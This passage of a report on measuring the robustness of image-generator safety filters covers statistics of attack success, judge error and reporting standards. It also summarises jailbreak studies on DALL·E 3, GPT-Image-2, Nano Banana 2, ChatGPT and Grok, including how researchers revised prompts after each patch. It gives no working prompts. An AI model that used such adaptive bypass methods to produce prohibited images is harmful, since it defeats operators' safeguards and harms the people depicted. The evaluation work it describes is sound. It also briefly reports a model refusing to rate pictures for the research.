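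The filter's threshold has to stay fixed throughout the evaluation. TIDIER includes a detector for kinds of hateful content missing from its database. With permissive settings, it caught 90% of such content and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless prompts. Stricter settings gave 79% and 3%, and the strictest gave 61% and 1%. Combining the detection rate from the first setting with the false-positive rate from the last would give 90% and 1%, which none of the three settings achieved.

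In the same study, a general language model that rewrote prompts had a lower prompt-toxicity score than TIDIER (0.12 versus 0.21). But it over-censored 82% of the harmless prompts, often by removing any mention of a person's identity, while TIDIER over-censored 12%.

### More than one try

If each picture has a 5% chance of being prohibited, the chance of at least one in four independent tries is

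1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

A tester who generates four pictures per prompt could report a rate nearly four times as high as one who generates a single picture. The judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly flags 6% of acceptable pictures, it will flag at least one picture in about 22% of sets of four acceptable pictures. This may help explain the disagreement about GPT-image-2. Both judges gave Li and colleagues' attack a rate of 22.22% with one picture per prompt, and their results differed only with four.

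Repetition helps an attacker less when the risk is concentrated in a few prompts. If one prompt in 20 always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 5% per picture, but four tries still succeed on only 5% of prompts. A prompt filter that always gives the same answer also limits the gain from repetition, because a blocked prompt produces nothing however often the attacker submits it. Against ShieldGemma, 32.00% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts passed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 30.00% of all the prompts succeeded with one picture and 30.67% with four, by MultiHeaded's count, so more tries could add very little.

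Comparisons between attacks are misleading when one gets more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a language-model study that reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack counted as successful if any of 392 outputs per request succeeded, while the older one had a single output. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance of success per output becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also submitted ordinary harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each, with its output made more random. At least one output succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised attacks in another study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge. To show that it adds something, an attack that gets many tries should therefore clearly outperform plain requests that get the same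 number.

Random seeds, which fix the starting noise, are another source of variation. Using the same seeds with and without a defence removes some of the chance differences, and Kaippilly Mana and colleagues did this throughout. But an attacker can always draw new seeds, so a defence also needs testing on several sets of seeds. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, an attack succeeded on 13.33% of prompts with one picture per prompt and on 12.00% with four. The rate could not have fallen if the single picture had been one of the four, so the two tests must have used different pictures.

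Studies need to report the query budget for the same reason. Ma and colleagues compared attacks after 20 rounds of refinement, but when they let their own attack run longer, its success rate kept rising until about round 250. Studies also need to report how they count success. Ma and colleagues' percentages for one category are consistent with a total of 600 prompts (30 starting prompts times 20 rounds), so they apparently counted the share of all attempts that worked. Other studies count the share of targets for which any attempt worked. If one attempt in 20 succeeded for every target, the first method would give 5% and the second 100%.

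### Sampling error

Many tests in this field use about 100 prompts, which leaves considerable uncertainty about the true success rates. At 95% confidence, AEIOU's 28 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 20% to 37%, and the 12 successes in 45 on GPT-image-2 with 16% to 41%. SafeGuider's adaptive results of 0.46% and 1.84% apparently represent one and four prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

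A test with no successes also sets only an upper limit on the true success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in 100 independent attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 3%. For larger samples, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the limit for 520 attempts as 0.57%. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no successes in 520 attempts 59% of the time, but that rate would still produce a large number of pictures on a service that handles millions of requests.

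Comparing two systems with low rates takes even more data. Kaur calculated that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. The designers' adaptive tests of prompt filters were all far smaller.

These calculations assume independent attempts, but pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If n results come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation within a group, the effective sample size is

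n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If a test generates four pictures for each of 100 prompts, and pictures from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 pictures give about as much information as 160 independent ones. A search that chooses each prompt based on the result of the last one counts as a single trial, however many prompts it tries. A hundred failed queries in one such search therefore do not justify the 3% upper limit on the success rate that 100 independent failures would.

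A confidence interval covers only the random variation expected from running the same attack on similar prompts, not how often a better attack would succeed. If the attack was too weak to beat any filter, no successes in 10,000 attempts would give a very narrow interval around a success rate that is useless for judging the filter.

### What a sound report contains

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result with both an exact number of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials. Testers normally have these figures already, so publishing them costs little. Other items below require additional experiments. A reader needs the following to judge a filter's robustness:

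- The threat model, including the number of queries allowed and whether the operator would suspend the account before the search finished.
- Results for fixed prompts and adaptive attacks in the same units, with the same judge, threshold and number of pictures per prompt.
- Several attacks of different kinds, with the result for each and the share of prompts on which at least one worked. Failed approaches belong in the report too. Tramèr and colleagues note that earlier papers usually described only the final, successful attack, leaving other researchers to guess how to find one.
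- Proof that the attack works when the defence is off or weakened. Ideally the tester would also know how often it beats strong defences. If an attack beats 90% of weak filters and 85% of strong ones, a failure multiplies the odds that the filter is strong by only 1.5.
- A curve of success against the number of queries, which continues until it levels off or reaches the limit in the threat model.
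- The false-positive rate on realistic harmless requests, measured at the threshold that the filter used during the attacks.
- The judge's version, threshold and error rates, checked against human labels, and the results from a second judge that shares nothing with the filter or the attack.
- Exact counts and confidence intervals, with a statement of what counts as one independent trial.
- A fresh adaptive attack after every change to the system, including retraining and a new threshold.

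## Observations of commercial image generators

In a 2026 study of three commercial image generators, an automated attack that learned from their responses obtained explicit nudity with 3% to 13% of its prompts. Older attacks almost never succeeded on the same models.

### An automated attack on live services

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at the firm White Circle attacked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 without access to the services' internals. On each service, their attack could make up to 2,500 calls to search for approaches that worked and another 1,500 to reuse the best ones. The researchers submitted each prompt three times and counted it as a success if a person confirmed explicit female nudity in at least one picture.

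| Model | Success while searching | Success while reusing the best approaches |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.5% | 3.3% |

Leonardo.ai, another commercial service, was much easier to break. There, 40% of prompts succeeded during the search stage alone.

The team also tried three older attacks, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MacPrompt. They succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on the open generators they were built for, which shows that the attacks were working properly, but never on DALL·E 3. The team then replayed about 2,000 released prompts from another attack. On DALL·E 3, 0.8% succeeded, according to an automatic judge, and none succeeded on GPT-Image-2. A tester who used only these older attacks and prompts would have concluded that both OpenAI models were almost impossible to break.

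Kharlapenko and colleagues had an interest in the older attacks doing badly, and they call their versions of those attacks "best effort" because some of the original material was private. But their account is supported by a controlled experiment in which they used OpenAI's moderation tool to filter both the inputs and outputs of an open generator, and varied only the tool's threshold for sexual content. Two older attacks, tuned at a permissive threshold, produced prohibited pictures in 8.3% and 13.0% of attempts at that threshold, but in none at a strict one. The new attack, which searched for prompts directly against the strict threshold, succeeded with 4.75% of its prompts on average. The strict threshold therefore stopped the attacks tuned elsewhere but only hindered the one that could adapt to it. It would probably also block many harmless requests.

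### What the human ratings changed

To check the automated judges, members of the team rated about 1,300 pictures as acceptable, borderline or explicit, and counted only the explicit ones as violations. NudeNet, the judge in many earlier studies, flagged 8% of the explicit pictures from DALL·E 3 and 5% of those from Nano Banana 2. InternVL2, a vision-language model, flagged 79% to 95% of the explicit pictures from the three main targets, but about two thirds of all the pictures it flagged were not explicit.

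Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given detailed written criteria, was the best available automated judge. It caught 70% to 91% of explicit pictures, but between a third and just under half of its flags were wrong. The team therefore used it to guide the attack and had people confirm the successes, which lowered the final success rate on DALL·E 3 from 24.4% to 13.3%. Some other language models were unusable as judges because they refused to assess the pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or failed on 261 of 582.

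The ratings also help explain some high success rates in earlier papers. One attack had a published success rate of 31% on DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran it, NudeNet counted a success for 17 of 33 prompts, but the calibrated judge found only three violations in 990 calls. Because the attack still looked successful by the older kind of measurement, a change in the service can't be the main reason for the lower figure. Using a weak judge to guide an attack can also make it less effective. When the calibrated judge guided the same attack, the share of prohibited pictures rose from 0.3% to 1.7%.

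The confirmed rates probably understate the attack's success, because people apparently reviewed only pictures that Gemini had flagged. They also depend on the judgement of the attack's own developers, who agreed with one another only moderately about nudity and less about other content. Still, they are better evidence than the 27% and 40% rates that Li and colleagues got for GPT-Image-2 from two automatic judges.

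### Whether newer models are easier to break

*Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, October 2026) relayed a claim that newer models are even more vulnerable to attacks seeking nude pictures. The nudity results in *RISE* suggest the opposite, since GPT-Image-2 was the hardest of the three models to break and DALL·E 3, from 2023, was the easiest. The order is different for other content.

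| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Most of the figures below the first row are estimates. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, for example, Gemini counted 54.9% of prompts as successes, but people confirmed only 38% of its flags in a sample, so the estimated success rate is 20.9%. The estimates for hate and suicide on the two newer models each depend on one person's labels for 30 flagged pictures.

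Even allowing for these errors, the newer models were clearly easier to break for self-injury and probably for graphic violence. On DALL·E 3, the usual attack succeeded so rarely in these two categories that the team switched to a different language model to write the prompts, but the rates stayed low. One possible reason is that newer generators draw such scenes more convincingly, so when a prompt passes the filters, people are more likely to recognise the picture as a violation. However, a model's age alone doesn't predict how well its filters work.

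### ChatGPT after each fix

Mindgard, a firm that attacks AI systems so that their developers can fix them, found in 2026 that ChatGPT would produce pictures of graphic injuries and apparent sexual violence. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which draws on BBC reporting from June, Mindgard warned OpenAI in May. Mindgard believes OpenAI then tried to block its prompt, but the researchers easily got around this. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but Mindgard found that slightly altered versions of the prompt still worked.

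Malwarebytes describes another Mindgard finding, from February, that also involved ChatGPT and nudity. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the later attack also worked on SpaceXAI's Grok, so the weakness was not limited to OpenAI's filters.

The exchange between Mindgard and OpenAI was in effect an unplanned adaptive test. Each time the defence changed, the researchers revised their prompt and tried it on the new version. If they had only resubmitted the original prompt, a block on it would have looked like a fix. Athalye and colleagues call for attacks to be adapted in the same way in formal evaluations of patched defences.

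The exchange shows only that, in the versions involved, someone with no inside knowledge could beat the filters after each of two changes. It doesn't give a success rate, which would require counting the failed attempts too. The changes may still have helped. If the first bypass took five attempts and the next took 500, OpenAI would have made real progress. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* reports that Rumman Chowdhury of the organisation Humane Intelligence calls securing AI a "cat-and-mouse game", but each round can still require more effort from the attacker.

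### Results that nobody can repeat

Unlike a downloaded model, a hosted service can change between tests. If a second team had tried Mindgard's original prompt in July and failed, its result would not have contradicted the one from May. The company might have blocked that prompt, retrained a filter, changed a threshold or replaced the generator, and an outsider could not tell which.

Operators don't always announce such changes. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a blog post based largely on user complaints, describes a sharp tightening of the filters in Google's Gemini app in late August. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The post also cites a tester's report that the same filters miss explicit pictures, but that report dates from 9 August, more than two weeks before the update, so it can't show how the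 tightened filters perform.

Researchers can reduce this problem by running everything they want to compare within the same few days. If they alternate a plain request, an older attack and a new attack, all three would face roughly the same system. A report should also give the dates, account type and moderation setting. OpenAI, for instance, offers developers a default setting and a more permissive one, and Kharlapenko and colleagues used the default for their GPT-Image-2 results. The companies' apps may have filters that their developer services lack, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

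Responsible disclosure makes exact replication even harder. Kharlapenko and colleagues keep their successful prompts private and contact the affected companies before publication. This protects the public, but the companies may change their filters in response to the study before anyone else tests the services.

### What OpenAI's own tests measure

OpenAI can test a known version of its own system and see what each layer does. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), it wrote prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures and had an automatic grader judge each result ten times. It then checked which violations each layer would have caught. The model also has a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing and often turns a prohibited request into an acceptable picture.

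| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed violations as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The filters missed three times as large a share of the violations in thinking mode as in standard mode, although the last row makes the two modes look equally safe. The generator had probably already avoided the obvious violations in thinking mode, leaving the subtle ones for the filters. If an adaptive attacker made thinking mode draw violations as often as standard mode does, and the filters still missed 12.5% of them, 2.75% of all pictures would be undetected violations, more than three times the reported share.

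The layers complemented each other well on these prompts. In standard mode, 27 violations escaped both layers, not many more than the 20 or so expected if the layers' errors were independent.

In September, OpenAI retested Images 2.0 as a baseline for Images 2.5. It found that 1.64% of prompts led to an undetected violation, nearly double the April figure. The prompts, grading or safeguards may have changed, so readers can't directly compare percentages from different system cards. In the September test, both versions of Images 2.5 had lower rates than Images 2.0, but neither improvement was statistically significant. The evaluation used what OpenAI calls "a fixed adversarial test set", so it didn't include attackers who try something else after a refusal.

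The *RISE* results give a rough idea of what such an attacker might add. The table compares OpenAI's September figures for Images 2.0 with the outside results for GPT-Image-2, the corresponding model for developers.

| Content | OpenAI's fixed prompts | Automated search in *RISE* |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content or nudity | 2.07% | 3.3% |
| Violence | 1.93% | 19.1% |
| Self-harm or self-injury | 1.51% | 11.2% |
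| Hate | 0.36% | 31.0% |

The two columns come from different prompts, judges and definitions, and the search had three tries per prompt. Three independent tries would raise OpenAI's figure for violence to 5.7% at most and the one for hate to 1.1%, so the number of tries can't explain the gaps in those rows. A looser definition could explain a good part of the gap for hate, because human raters agreed least about that category. For nudity, three tries at OpenAI's rate would give about 6%, more than the search achieved, so the comparison shows no advantage for the adaptive attacker.

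### Plain language and ordinary users

Many of the strongest attacks in the research literature require gradients, access to a filter's internals or thousands of queries. Hardly any users have these, so critics often object that tests using such attacks measure a rare danger, and that operators would learn more about the threats they face from simpler tests.

Results from live services partly support this. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, tried five kinds of plain-language prompt on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, with 150 attempts for each kind on each service. They report success rates from 49% to 74%. The prompts needed no software and no technical knowledge. (The 74.47% in the paper's abstract comes from a separate test on Stable Diffusion.)

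These rates are far above those in *RISE*, mainly, it seems, because the standard for success was lower. Mustafa and colleagues relied on existing safety checkers and "qualitative inspection", and some of their requests describe scenes that a strict rater might call borderline or acceptable. Four of the 20 rates, such as 62.33%, are also impossible if each of 150 attempts either succeeded or failed, though they would fit if some attempts counted as half a success. The study is good evidence that people can get pictures near or beyond the limits of the rules by choosing their words carefully, but it does little to show that half of all such attempts produce clear violations.

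Mustafa and colleagues used the same three judges for every attack on Stable Diffusion. The best optimised attack succeeded 87% of the time, while their plain-language attacks averaged between 46% and 72%. (The paper prints lower averages for the plain-language attacks than its individual results give.) Technical skill therefore helped, but attackers could often succeed without it. A filter that fails against plain-language attacks needs fixing regardless of how it performs in gradient-based tests.

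People who want prohibited pictures may also avoid well-defended services. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that the campaign group AI Forensics tested the nine most-used picture-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Seven made a fake nude in response to a basic request. Commercial services still attract attackers because they are convenient and produce realistic results, but easier options probably reduce the number who will spend days on a difficult filter.

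### Account limits, sharing and automation

Laboratory tests usually leave out what a service can do after refusing a request, such as slowing down repeated requests, reviewing the account's history or closing the account. OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring of image generation, both during and after requests. For biological risks, reasoning models and human reviewers check for patterns of misuse that can lead to a suspension.

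Such limits could matter a great deal because a search on a well-defended service takes many attempts. The rates in *RISE* imply that the attack on GPT-Image-2 found about 29 successful prompts in 4,000 calls, or about one for every 140 calls. On DALL·E 3 it found one for every 36. A person typing requests by hand might give up long before finding one, and a service that monitored repeated refusals would have many chances to detect the search. Monitoring is less effective against plain-language prompts that work within a few tries.

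Attackers can learn from one another. Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025) describes users trading advice in a Reddit forum until Reddit banned the forum. The difference between the two stages of *RISE* suggests how much such advice can help. Suppose a service closes an account after 20 prompts, and each prompt has an independent chance of success. At the search stage's success rate on GPT-Image-2, 26% of accounts would get at least one prohibited picture before closure, compared with 49% at the reuse stage's rate.

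Automation further weakens the objection that these attacks are unrealistic. Kharlapenko and colleagues used a publicly available language model to write the nudity prompts, without training it for the task, and most of their running cost was for calls to the image services. Once someone had built a similar program, a person with no knowledge of gradients could run it. The attacker would still need enough accounts to make thousands of calls, so the operator's ability to link one person's accounts could matter as much as the limit on each account. Tests could measure this by continuing until the operator intervenes and reporting the number of prohibited pictures obtained by then. OpenAI does not report in either of its two system cards how many attempts an account can make before it intervenes.
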